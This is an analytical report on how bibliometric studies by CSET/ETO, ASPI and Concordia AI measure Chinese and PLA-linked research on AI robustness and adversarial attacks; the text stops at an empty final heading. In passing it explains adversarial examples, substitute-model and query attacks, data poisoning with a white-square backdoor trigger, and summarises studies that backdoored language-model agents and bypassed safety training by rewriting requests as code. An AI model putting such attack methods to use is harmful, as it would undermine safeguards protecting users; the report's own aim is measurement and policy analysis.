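# Measuring Chinese military-linked research on AI robustness and security through publication data

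## What is being counted, and why

Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, citations and author affiliations. Over the past several years, a handful of groups outside the Chinese military have used it to study Chinese research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail, how attackers can make them fail, and how engineers can show that they will not. The groups want to know how much of this research China produces and how much comes from institutions with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They also want to learn from it whether the PLA treats AI reliability as a priority and how much confidence it has in fielded AI, meaning AI in systems that military units use rather than in research prototypes. They use publications because outsiders can read the journals but cannot attend PLA weapons trials.

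Two of the groups are at Georgetown University in Washington. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in January 2019 and describes itself, in Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), as studying how emerging technologies affect security. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, turns the centre's publication data into public tools such as the *Research Almanac*, a dashboard of research trends by country and institution. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, keeps a public tracker of Chinese universities and their military ties. Concordia AI, which the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* describes as an independent organisation in Beijing, compiles lists of Chinese AI safety papers by hand. RAND is an American research organisation that has long worked for the US military. Schmid's *An Open-Source Method for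 Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing* (2021) sets out RAND's method for comparing countries, which combines highly cited publications, the density of research networks, patents and organisational capacity.

### How an image recogniser fails

An image recogniser learns from a large set of labelled pictures which patterns go with which label. It can then label new pictures, as long as they resemble the ones it learned from. An introductory CSET brief gives the example of a model that sorts cats from dogs. If the model was trained on black-and-white photographs, it will probably work on colour ones, but it cannot recognise a fish if it was never trained on any. People cannot always predict which inputs will be too unfamiliar for the model to handle.

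A few small stickers on a stop sign can make a car's sign-recognition model read it as a speed limit, though a human driver still sees a stop sign. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses this case to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system fail. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate which small changes push its answer from one label to another. Without that access, the attacker can query the model repeatedly and work from its answers, or build a substitute model, find an attack that fools it, and try the same attack on the target. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recent query methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The substitute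 route matters more to militaries, because they can seldom query an enemy's targeting software.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to corrupt what the model learns. In a variant called a backdoor, he might add a small white square to some training pictures and give them all the label he wants. The trained model then behaves normally except on pictures with a white square, which it gives that label.

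Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs are unfamiliar, noisy or manipulated. Toner and Acharya include both deliberate attacks and accidental failures, such as those caused by using a model in a setting it was not trained for. Vassilev and colleagues include only attacks and exclude ordinary inaccuracy. A study that uses the narrower definition will find fewer papers, even if the amount of research is the same.

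Adversarial machine learning covers both attacks on models and defences against them, and so far the attacks have been more successful. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how another team broke thirteen published defences. Adversarial training is among the few approaches that have held up. Engineers generate attacks during training and train the model on them with the correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on normal inputs.

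In verification, an engineer takes a picture x that the model f labels correctly, sets a limit ε on how much it can be altered, and tries to prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every altered picture x′ within that limit. Software can do this for small networks with automated logic solvers, and for somewhat larger ones by approximation. Vassilev and colleagues point out that these methods scale poorly, require a lot of computation, and handle only certain mathematical operations. The proof also covers only alterations within the limit, so a model proven robust to faint noise may still misread a sign half covered in snow. Where proof isn't feasible, engineers have to rely on testing and evaluation, which uses trials to establish whether a system performs well enough to use.

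### Why a military cares

In war, unlike in most civilian uses, someone has a standing reason to look for inputs that break a model. Satellite images from the autumn of 2023 showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres on their wings. About a year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said on a Washington panel that a model that looks for planes from above has trouble once there are tyres on the wings. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, her remark confirmed that the tyres were there to confuse missiles that match their view of a target against stored images. Moore was more worried that if it takes six months to label new pictures and retrain the model, the enemy can swap the tyres for something else the next day.

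Putting a tyre on a wing requires no calculation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar civilian case, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. Such methods make it harder to count the relevant papers, because the best-known academic work concerns subtle, optimised changes to an image, while much of what an enemy will try in the field is closer to camouflage. Research on that may appear under headings such as target recognition, where a search for "adversarial" will miss it.

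The Americans do not think they have solved the problem either. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a 24-month programme to build a team that attacks the military's own AI in realistic exercises. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there was no well-developed way to check AI already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities. DARPA added that most published attacks came from laboratories where the researchers had full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings.

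A method for fooling target recognisers is equally useful to an army that wants to mislead enemy drones and to one that wants to harden its own. A count of adversarial papers mixes the two motives, so a reader needs other evidence to separate them before inferring confidence or worry from the count.

### The Chinese military research system

The PLA does much of its research in its own institutions. Its Ground Force, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force each have academies and research institutes. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading institute for military theory and technology, and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), its main science and engineering university, sit above the services. The Seven Sons of National Defence are outside the PLA but close to it. They are seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology with large defence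 research programmes, and one of them, Northwestern Polytechnical University, is known for drone research. State conglomerates such as the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation build the weapons. Civilian bodies can also be deeply involved. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) mentions the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which works on underwater robots, has cooperation agreements with most of the prominent defence companies and often publishes with naval authors. The state encourages such ties through a strategy of military-civil fusion, which aims to bring ideas from the civilian sector into military use.

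That arrangement makes it hard to define "military research". A paper is PLA-affiliated if at least one author lists a PLA unit, academy or university. The wider defence-linked category includes papers from the Seven Sons, the conglomerates, and other institutes and firms with documented military ties, though analysts disagree about its boundaries.

### One word for safety and security

English separates safety, which is about harm in general, from security, which implies an attacker. Chinese uses 安全 (anquan) for both, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observes. So 人工智能安全 ("AI anquan") may refer to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, the theft of a model's files, or a sticker that makes an image-recognition system misread a stop sign.

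Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese term. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper on the subject uses "security" in its title, but the passage on what the term implies begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and long-standing ethical worries about AI, which most English readers would call safety. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) writes "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, and limits its scope to safety. It therefore excludes the protection of model files, data and computing facilities. It also excludes lethal autonomous weapons, because Concordia AI wanted to stay with non-military risks. It includes robustness to adversarial attack, which belongs to both fields.

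The Chinese word 安全 also has a political meaning. Concordia AI found that several influential Chinese industry associations had set up AI 安全 projects, but mainly on content and data security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to how the state understands the term, and that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads on AI standards, answers to the Party's propaganda department. A keyword search for 安全 can therefore return work on filtering online speech alongside work on deceiving radar.

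Dropping the word does not solve the problem, because many papers on adversarial attacks use neither "safety" nor "security" and refer only to attacks, noise or recognition. The English label is not much more precise. ETO's category of AI safety includes unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment (getting a system to act on human values) as well as robustness, so a country's total for AI safety is a poor measure of its research on robustness.

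### From database to number

A bibliometric study has four steps: choose a database, define the subject, assign papers to institutions, and count. The choices made at each step can change the result.

A study can count only the papers in its database. ETO's tools use the Merged Academic Corpus, which holds more than 280 million articles from five commercial and open-access platforms, according to ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus. Its Chinese coverage is thin, and worse than in earlier versions, because ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to the Chinese sources. The Research Almanac also leaves out every article without an English title or abstract. Including the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language journals, which dates from 1988, therefore changes which papers a study counts. ETO warns that data for the latest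 two years may be materially incomplete, and its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives 2019 to 2024 as the current range. No database holds unpublished research, and that gap is presumably wide for a military.

Defining the subject takes the most judgment. Toner and Acharya worked with research clusters, groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the group. They drew up a list of keywords from three overviews of AI safety, leaving out "distributional shift", a standard term for changed conditions, because it is common throughout machine learning. They then kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They cut these to 13 by reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each, and to eight by checking a random sample from those 13. Three of the eight were on robustness. Clusters include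 papers that a keyword search would miss, but they also include papers on other subjects, such as the work on using AI for cybersecurity in one of the three robustness clusters. Clusters also change as new papers appear. CSET's map changed so much before the brief came out that the original clusters no longer existed, and Toner and Acharya had to list the nearest matches.

ETO trained a classifier instead. Its staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. When colleagues independently marked 256 of them again, the labels matched 75 percent of the time, which suggests that the category is not firm even for specialists. On articles that people had labelled, 73.1 percent of the classifier's picks were correct, and it found 79.8 percent of the relevant ones. If 1,000 articles were truly relevant, the classifier would find 798 of them and wrongly include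 about 294 others. Its total of about 1,090 would be only 9 percent too high because the errors partly cancel. They may not cancel for a single country or institution, and there is less reason to expect it in smaller groups.

The Almanac assigns papers to institutions by the address on the paper, according to ETO's *Documentation*. If a professor moves from Texas to Tokyo, her old articles still count for the United States and her new ones count for Japan. The Merged Academic Corpus does not group sub-organisations under their parents, so an analyst who wants everything from the PLA has to know, and search for, each of its academies, institutes and units. Some articles have no address, and these count towards the world total but not towards any country. Murdick and colleagues, who matched papers to China's military and police, used self-reported affiliations and did not check for second appointments.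 They also left out research that the security forces had funded elsewhere, so papers by a civilian professor on a military grant do not appear in their figures.

ETO uses full counting, which gives every country or institution on a paper one point, however many authors it supplied. If a paper has one author from NUDT and five from a civilian university, full counting credits each institution with one paper. Fractional counting divides the credit among the authors, so NUDT gets one sixth of a paper and the civilian university five sixths. Full counting works for measuring how many papers the PLA contributed to, but it tends to inflate the totals of institutions that collaborate a lot. Fractional counting better reflects how much of the work each institution did.

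Many studies also count high-impact papers, those among the 10 percent most cited in their field and year, to gauge quality as well as volume. The Almanac has a similar option that ranks articles by citations within each year. But a database counts only the citations it contains, so if most readers of a Chinese military paper publish in journals outside the database, the paper will appear to have had few readers.

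## Country totals for robustness and adversarial research

China ranks first and the United States second in both ETO's and ASPI's country totals for research on attacking and defending AI models. For AI safety as a whole, ETO puts the United States first, with almost twice China's total, using the same database and years. The evidence suggests that the rankings differ partly because Chinese researchers prefer attacks and defences to the rest of AI safety, and partly because ETO draws the two categories in ways that do not match.

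### Adversarial machine learning since 2019

From 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning with at least one author at a Chinese organisation. That is 27 percent of the world total of roughly 33,000. American organisations have 6,064 articles, or 18 percent, and Indian ones 3,848, or 12 percent. No other country has more than 4 percent. China's output was 105 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, while America's was 9 percent lower.

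The growth rates leave little doubt that China's lead emerged during these six years, even though ETO's data for the latest two may be incomplete. If each country's output had changed by a constant percentage each year, both would have published a little over 1,000 articles in 2019, and in 2024 China would have published about 2,100 and the United States about 960. Actual output will have changed less smoothly.

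China has 1,084 of the most-cited tenth of articles, or 32 percent, and the United States has 854, or 26 percent. Both countries have larger shares here than among all articles, mainly because India's share drops from 12 percent to 5 percent. About 12 percent of Chinese articles are in the most-cited tenth, slightly above the world average, compared with 14 percent of American articles and 22 percent of Singaporean ones.

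The gap looks wider in average citations, at 43 per American article and 26 per Chinese article. This comparison favors the American articles because papers collect citations as they age and more of the Chinese papers are recent. The top-tenth figures avoid this problem by ranking each article only against others from the same year.

### Why the safety total comes out the other way

Over the same six years, ETO counts 11,829 AI safety articles from the United States, 21 percent of the world total, and 6,772 from China, or 12 percent. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the US share is 30 percent and China's is 16 percent. But China's output grew 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, while US output grew 66 percent. If growth was steady, China would have gone from about 460 safety articles in 2019 to about 2,100 in 2024, and the United States from about 1,500 to about 2,500. The US lead would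 have shrunk from more than three to one to less than 20 percent.

AI safety covers much more than attacks and defences. ETO defines it as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Its staff count work on robustness, explainability, bias, fairness, human values and the training of people who use AI. A paper on removing racial bias from a lending model counts the same as one on fooling image classifiers with stickers on stop signs.

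Chinese researchers have been less active in some of these other areas. Toner and Acharya found in 2022 that China's robustness research was growing quickly but that the country lagged far behind the United States in interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers. The two countries' different research priorities therefore explain part of the reversal.

ETO defines research on adversarial inputs as part of AI safety, so the adversarial total should be smaller than the safety total. Yet China has 8,984 articles in the adversarial category and 6,772 in the safety category, and India has 3,848 and 2,327. ETO's safety classifier misses about a fifth of relevant articles, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. If all 8,984 Chinese articles were about attacks and defences, the classifier should have found roughly 7,170 of them, which is more than the 6,772 in the whole Chinese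 safety category.

ETO's criteria for safety research may explain part of the shortfall. ETO told its staff that an article is less likely to qualify if it uses better benchmark scores as evidence of its value. Many papers on attacks do this by reporting how often a new method fools a standard set of models. But a rule about borderline papers is unlikely to exclude thousands of articles, so the adversarial category probably also includes many papers that have little to do with security.

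### What ETO admits as adversarial

ETO has more than one way of sorting papers into subjects, and for AI safety it uses a trained classifier. Its staff labelled articles by hand and wrote 69 rules that look for particular words, phrases or dates, and 14 that look at groups of similar papers. They used these rules to tag a larger set of articles provisionally, then trained the classifier on those tags. The classifier still relies heavily on keywords, but it can weigh many of them at once.

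ETO lists no classifier for adversarial machine learning, so it presumably scores articles on this subject by comparing texts, as it does for other narrow subjects. A program turns the Wikipedia articles on each subject into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does the same for every research article. Texts on similar topics get similar embeddings, so the closer an article's embedding is to the subject's, the higher the article scores for that subject.

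According to ETO, an article usually counts towards a subject if that subject is among its three highest scores. ETO calls this a liberal standard and warns that its subject totals may be higher than users expect. It also says the scores are reliable in the aggregate but sometimes wrong for a single article. An article only loosely connected to adversarial machine learning can count towards that subject if few others fit it better.

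The papers most likely to be wrongly included in these totals are those on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network produces fake images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing. The "adversary" is the other network in training, not someone attacking a finished system. Engineers use GANs to sharpen blurred pictures or to make extra training data, such as radar images of vehicles they seldom get to photograph. GAN papers share much of their vocabulary with papers on attacks, so a method that compares texts could easily confuse the two.

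ETO does not specify in its documentation whether the count includes GAN papers. If it includes many, that could explain the American decline, because diffusion models largely replaced GANs in image generation in the early 2020s and American laboratories were among the first to switch. Otherwise it is hard to see why American work on attacks and defences would have shrunk while American safety research grew by two thirds. This is a guess, which ETO could test by having its staff read a few hundred titles, as they did for AI safety. Until someone tests it, it is safer to read the 27 percent as China's share of research that uses adversarial methods of any kind.

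### ASPI's keyword search

For each technology, ASPI's analysts write a keyword query with terms to include and exclude, and run it on Web of Science, a commercial database of journals and conference papers. They then keep only the high-impact papers. The tracker began in March 2023 with 44 technologies. That June, ASPI added seven more, including adversarial AI, because they mattered to AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

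In ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* (2023), China has 30.9 percent of the high-impact papers from 2018 to 2022 in the category ASPI then called "Adversarial AI – reverse engineering". The United States has 25.1 percent, and the three AUKUS countries together have 33.7 percent. Reverse engineering a model means working out its parameters or training data from its answers.

*ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) uses a later window, 2019–2023, in which China's lead over the United States is wider, at 31.1 percent to 19.5 percent. It also compares the two countries' annual output of high-impact papers back to 2003. In adversarial AI, China overtook the United States in 2019, which fits the rough estimate from ETO's growth rates.

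ASPI's 2024 search found 8,409 papers over 21 years, about a quarter of the number ETO finds over six years. Part of the difference comes from the databases, since ETO's corpus includes preprints and ASPI's source, Web of Science, takes only outlets that its editors have selected. The rest must come from the query, because the results of a keyword search depend on the words chosen. Wong Leung and colleagues give the example of "microsatellites", which means small satellites to engineers and repeating stretches of DNA to geneticists. ASPI's analysts remove such false matches by hand.

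ASPI keeps its queries secret so that no country or institution can tailor its papers to the ranking. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the analysts filter out the phrase "generative adversarial". The small size of the category suggests that they do.

### Dividing the credit for a paper

ETO and ASPI also credit papers differently. Suppose five people write a paper. Three work at NUDT, one lists both NUDT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one works at a university in Singapore. ETO uses full counting, so China and Singapore each get one paper.

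ASPI uses fractional counting. It gives each author a fifth of the paper, or 0.2, and divides an author's fifth again if he lists more than one institution. The sum for China is:

3 × 0.2 (the three NUDT authors) + 0.1 (the fourth author's NUDT half) + 0.1 (his Academy half) = 0.8

Singapore gets the remaining 0.2. Among institutions, NUDT gets 0.7, the Academy 0.1 and the Singaporean university 0.2, whereas ETO would credit each of the three with a whole paper.

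Fractional credits for a paper always add up to one, but ETO's add up to two in this example, so its country percentages can sum to more than 100.

These differences make it risky to treat one source as confirmation of the other. ETO and ASPI report similar Chinese shares of top-cited papers, 32 and 31.1 percent, but they count different sets of papers under different rules, and their American shares are much further apart, at 26 and 19.5 percent. Both sources still support the weaker conclusion that China is ahead and has been since about 2019.

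### Comparing one edition with the next

ETO and ASPI regularly reissue their figures, but successive editions do not necessarily show a trend. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023. The table lists the shares from both reports alongside ETO's current shares and those from ASPI's two editions for adversarial AI, which cover only high-impact papers.

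| Subject and years | China, all papers | US, all papers | China, top-cited 10% | US, top-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2017–2022 | 12% | 40% | 20% | 58% |
| AI safety, 2018–2023 | 12% | 30% | 18% | 44% |
| AI safety, 2019–2024 | 12% | 21% | 16% | 30% |
| Adversarial AI, 2018–2022 | – | – | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial AI, 2019–2023 | – | – | 31.1% | 19.5% |

The apparent halving of America's share of safety research between ETO's first and current editions does not just reflect changes in research output. The first edition had about 30,000 articles, 40 percent of them American, or about 12,000. The second had about 45,000, 30 percent of them American, or about 13,500. The current edition has 11,829 American articles, about 1,700 fewer than the second. The American total should have risen, because the current edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American output was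 66 percent higher than in 2019.

The fall from 40 to 21 percent almost certainly comes from a change in method. ETO updated its data sources and its system for matching authors to organisations in August 2025, according to the change log for its corpus. It describes the new affiliation data as more accurate, which would mean that the older editions credited the United States with too many papers. Whether or not they did, the fall cannot show how American research changed. Growth rates within one edition are safer to use, because ETO applies the same method to the first year and the last.

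The change between ASPI's two editions needs similar care. China's share hardly moved, so the gap widened because the American share fell by 5.6 points. The two five-year windows differ only in that the second replaces 2018 with 2023. If every year had the same number of papers, the American share would have to be 28 points lower in 2023 than in 2018 to produce that fall. The field grew quickly, which gives later years more weight, so the real drop could be smaller, but it would still have to be large.

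ASPI also revised the search terms for all its technologies between the editions and dropped "reverse engineering" from the name of this one. These changes probably explain some of the American fall. Only 977 papers on adversarial AI reached the top tenth in 21 years, so 5.6 points amount to at most 55 papers.

ASPI has updated the tracker twice since then, but its summaries give no separate figure for adversarial AI, and users must now sign up for the full data. The summaries still suggest that the United States did not lead in adversarial AI in either update. Wong Leung and colleagues name the seven technologies in which it led in the 2024 edition, and adversarial AI is not one of them. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, reports that China had taken the lead in one of the seven, small satellites, and that the United States led in two of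 ten newly added technologies. The remaining six and the two new ones add up to eight, the total ASPI gives for the United States for 2020–2024.

According to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, China took the lead in three more of those eight technologies for 2021–2025 and led in 69 of 74 overall, so it must still lead in adversarial AI. The field does not seem to have reached ASPI's "high" rating for monopoly risk, which requires the leading country to have more than three times the output of its nearest competitor and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. ASPI gives that rating to four artificial intelligence technologies. Two are machine learning and data analytics, and the others are presumably generative AI and computer vision, which had the rating a few months earlier.

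### Whether China favours the subject

A country that publishes many AI papers will also publish many adversarial ones, so China's 31 percent share of adversarial AI does not by itself show a special interest in the subject. For comparison, Wong Leung and colleagues give China 36.5 percent of high-impact papers in ASPI's general machine learning category for 2019–2023, and the United States 15.4 percent. China's share of adversarial AI is about 0.85 times its share of machine learning, while the American share is about 1.27 times. Relative to its machine learning research as a whole, the United States therefore concentrates more on attacks and defences than China does, and the earlier edition has the same pattern.

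China's share of high-impact papers on adversarial AI is also lower than its share in fields with an obvious military use. In the same edition, its share is 51.5 percent for electronic warfare, 42.7 percent for radar, 38.4 percent for drones and swarms, and 34.3 percent for the operation of autonomous systems. If Chinese research funders wanted reliable AI in weapons as much as the weapons themselves, one might expect the adversarial AI share to be closer to these figures.

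These country totals are weak evidence about the PLA in particular, because they cover all of China and none of the ten organisations with the most articles in ETO's adversarial category belongs to the PLA. Military researchers could be very interested in the subject while researchers at the civilian universities that dominate the total are not, or the reverse.

### CSET's earlier clusters and the missing count of verification

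The United States was ahead on CSET's figures a few years ago. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters of safety research contained 15,197 papers, 6,154 of them in the three clusters on robustness. The largest of the three, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Another had 967 papers on adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors. The last had 781 papers on testing and verifying machine learning systems, including some work on adversarial examples.

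These three clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014. Growth started slowly around 2015 and took off around 2017. Between 2018 and 2020 both countries' output rose quickly, but American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. ETO's growth rates and ASPI's high-impact papers put the crossover at about 2019.

Toner and Acharya's method of choosing papers may explain part of the disagreement. Their hand check found about 96 percent of the largest cluster relevant to robustness. If GAN papers inflate ETO's Chinese total, a hand-checked set would show a smaller Chinese share, as this one does. But clustering papers by citation has its own bias, because it more easily misses work outside the mainstream, and most of the famous work in those years was American. The clusters also stop at about 2020, and the totals have changed most since then.

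None of the counts separates out verification research. The 781-paper cluster comes closest, but it combines verification with testing, and Toner and Acharya do not break it down by country. ETO's definition of AI safety includes testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems in the settings where people use them, but ETO publishes no separate total for that work. ASPI has no such category. These databases therefore cannot show whether China is investing in proving that its systems work, as opposed to finding new ways to break them.

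The cluster sizes suggest that research on testing and verification is scarce everywhere, since only about one in eight papers in the robustness clusters belonged to the cluster on that topic. Toner and Acharya say the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn researchers away from related problems. This gap matters to militaries because a commander deciding whether to use a system needs to know how often it will fail, and finding a new attack does little to establish that.

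### Papers in Chinese

ETO's Almanac and ASPI's tracker both leave out most research in Chinese. The Almanac can still include articles from Chinese journals that print English abstracts, but ETO's corpus often lacks those journals. In its public dataset, ETO leaves the subject label blank for articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract, rather than marking them as irrelevant.

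Web of Science has the same gap. Of the 6.8 million papers in ASPI's dataset, 98.42 percent are in English and 0.76 percent in Chinese. Among the highly cited papers, which ASPI uses to calculate its shares, 99.97 percent are in English and 0.02 percent in Chinese. Wong Leung and colleagues left out the Chinese Science Citation Database because they worried that researchers might raise one another's citation counts, and they trusted Web of Science's stricter selection to limit this.

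Toner and Acharya had Chinese-language data because CSET's corpus still included CNKI at the time. As an informal check, they searched with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no additional clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers in these areas either publish in English or cite enough English-language work to end up in the same clusters. This is some evidence that there was no separate Chinese-language school of safety research around 2020. But the check looked for whole clusters and could not detect scattered papers, so it does not show how many papers in Chinese are missing from today's totals.

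Adding papers in Chinese would raise China's total and leave America's almost unchanged. Omitting them therefore makes ETO's 27 percent figure for China too low, though GAN papers may push it the other way. The effect on high-impact shares is harder to predict, because papers in Chinese get many of their citations from other papers in Chinese that neither database includes.

The undercount is probably greatest for the PLA. Military engineers have good reasons to publish in Chinese-language journals. A paper there on deceiving a drone's target recogniser would usually be missing from both ETO's 8,984 articles and ASPI's 8,409.

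## Concordia AI's hand-selected lists of Chinese safety papers

Concordia AI's staff pick papers one at a time, whereas ETO sorts them with software and ASPI's analysts start from a keyword search. Concordia puts its selections in a public database and reports on them in successive editions of *The State of AI Safety in China*. By the end of 2024 its lists held a few hundred papers, nearly all about chatbots and other large models, while ETO had thousands. The lists show fairly well who in China works on the safety of those models, but they leave out most of the robustness research that a military would publish.

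### Which papers qualify

The two main conditions for the spring 2024 edition are that a paper or preprint has a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and that it studies a frontier model. Concordia AI uses "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models, which at the time included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and for narrow models that could do serious harm, such as those for bioengineering. GPT-3 was too weak to qualify. AlphaGo, which plays a board game, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counted as low-risk. Most of the listed papers are about large models or AI for scientific research.

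Concordia AI wanted a clearly defined set of papers that it could be confident about, and it acknowledges that the rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. But the rule makes most decisions easy. The lists can include a paper on fooling GPT-4, and they exclude one that uses a GAN to sharpen radar images, even if that paper often uses the word "adversarial".

Deciding which work counts as Chinese takes more judgment. The research groups that Concordia AI singles out include Microsoft Research Asia, which is American-owned, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, although ByteDance researchers in the United States did the safety work in question. ETO goes by the address on the paper and would presumably credit that work to the United States. Concordia AI's wording of the rule also varies. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2025), describes the database in a review of 2024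 as covering papers by Chinese institutions, while the earlier report refers to Chinese authors. This may only be loose phrasing, but a Chinese student at an American university would qualify under the earlier wording and not the later one.

### Where robustness falls

Concordia AI sorts the papers into categories adapted from Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher. Alignment covers work on controlling what AI systems are inclined to do and making their actions good for society. Robustness means resilience to outside disturbances. Systemic safety covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. Monitoring includes interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and other topics such as trojans, also called backdoors.

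This scheme splits adversarial machine learning between robustness and monitoring. Trojans belong to monitoring, yet the 2024 edition's first example of robustness research is a paper on backdoor attacks. Tests of robustness are just as hard to place. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Shanghai AI Lab's evaluation platform, OpenCompass, includes a benchmark of how well language models withstand adversarial attacks. A paper on such a benchmark could go under either category. The robustness category is therefore likely to miss some relevant papers that are on the list.

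In the first edition, in October 2023, Concordia AI judged Chinese research on robustness to be internationally notable. It found less variety in Chinese work on alignment, which mostly used versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. By May 2024 alignment had become the largest category and had spread to new topics, while research on robustness remained strong. Early in 2025 Concordia AI reported that research had stayed concentrated on these two areas throughout 2024.

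The robustness papers in the 2024 edition have little in common with the stop-sign work that dominates the older literature:

- Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as shopping online. The attacks often worked.
- A Tsinghua University group and the company RealAI tested whether altered images could mislead Bard and GPT-4V, two commercial chatbots that accept pictures.
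- Shanghai AI Lab rewrote ordinary requests as computer code to see whether a model's safety training still held.
- The same Tsinghua group built a team of chatbots to attack systems in which several agents work together.

The Tsinghua study of Bard and GPT-4V comes closest to a military problem because outsiders cannot inspect either model, just as they could not inspect an enemy's recognition software. The other three papers concern language and tool use. They matter to an army that wants to use chatbots for planning or office work, but they have no direct bearing on whether a missile can recognise an aircraft.

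### What the frontier rule excludes

Concordia AI leaves out lethal autonomous weapons and most of AI security, but lifting those exclusions would bring in very little military research, because the frontier rule would still keep out most work on radar, sonar and image recognition. The image-recognition model on a drone is usually a small network that does one job, partly because it has to run on the hardware aboard. A paper on hiding a ship from such a network is not about general-purpose models or AI for science, so the rule would exclude it.

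Interpretability gives an idea of how much research the rule can remove. In 2023, Concordia AI found that several Chinese labs had explored the subject extensively, particularly for computer vision. Interpretability was relatively scarce in the 2024 edition, which Concordia AI attributed partly to much of the work being on models smaller than frontier ones, so the researchers may still have been publishing. The rule has probably removed much of the robustness research too, because that field also developed around image classifiers.

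Concordia AI's rate for 2024 comes to a little over 200 papers for the year, roughly a tenth of the Chinese safety articles that ETO's growth rates imply. The frontier rule accounts for only part of the difference, because ETO also defines safety more broadly.

The boundary may matter less in future, because large models are being built into machines. The notes to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode on Chinese AI safety, highlight two papers on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and work out how a robot should move. *When Alignment Fails* (November 2025) is about adversarial attacks on these models, and *STRONG-VLA* (April 2026) is about training them to withstand disturbed inputs. If a drone used such a model, research on fooling it would be both frontier safety work and plainly relevant to a military, although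 Concordia AI's weapons exclusion might still keep out the papers most explicitly about weapons.

### Growth between editions

The published figures in the table show more papers per month in each update than in the one before. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), a news report on the edition Concordia AI released in July 2026.

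| Published | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | – | 13 |
| May 2024 | 6 in the first seven months, nearly 15 in the last six | 11 |
| Early 2025 | about 7 in 2023, 18 in 2024 | 24 |
| July 2026 | about 36 in June 2025, 57 in April 2026 | 28 |

The two earlier sets of monthly figures are consistent with each other. The average rose from six papers a month from April to October 2023 to nearly 15 over the following six months, which implies a jump over the winter, about a year after ChatGPT came out. Output then stayed near 18 a month through 2024. Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off, but thought work on agents and on AI in robots could speed up growth again. By June 2025 the monthly figure had doubled.

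The latest figures are for single months, which can be unusual, since researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines. April 2026 does not seem to have been unusual, because Cognitive Revolution puts output at 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of the year. It also says output has risen more than tenfold since 2023, from a couple of papers a month. That may be true if the starting point is the earliest months in the database, but the rise is about eightfold from Concordia AI's own 2023 average of seven a month.

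Some of this growth may come from researchers changing the models they study. If a professor attacked image classifiers in 2021 and GPT-4V in 2024, only her later papers would qualify, though she had worked on robustness throughout. The same happens across the field as general-purpose models replace specialised ones in ordinary research. The "frontier" label also soon goes out of date. GPT-3.5 qualified in 2024, and if Concordia AI kept that threshold, almost any paper on a current language model would pass by 2026. If it raised the threshold, it would exclude papers that once counted. Either choice affects the trend, so an eightfold rise in frontier safety papers does not show that Chinese interest in making AI reliable rose eightfold.

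### The key research groups

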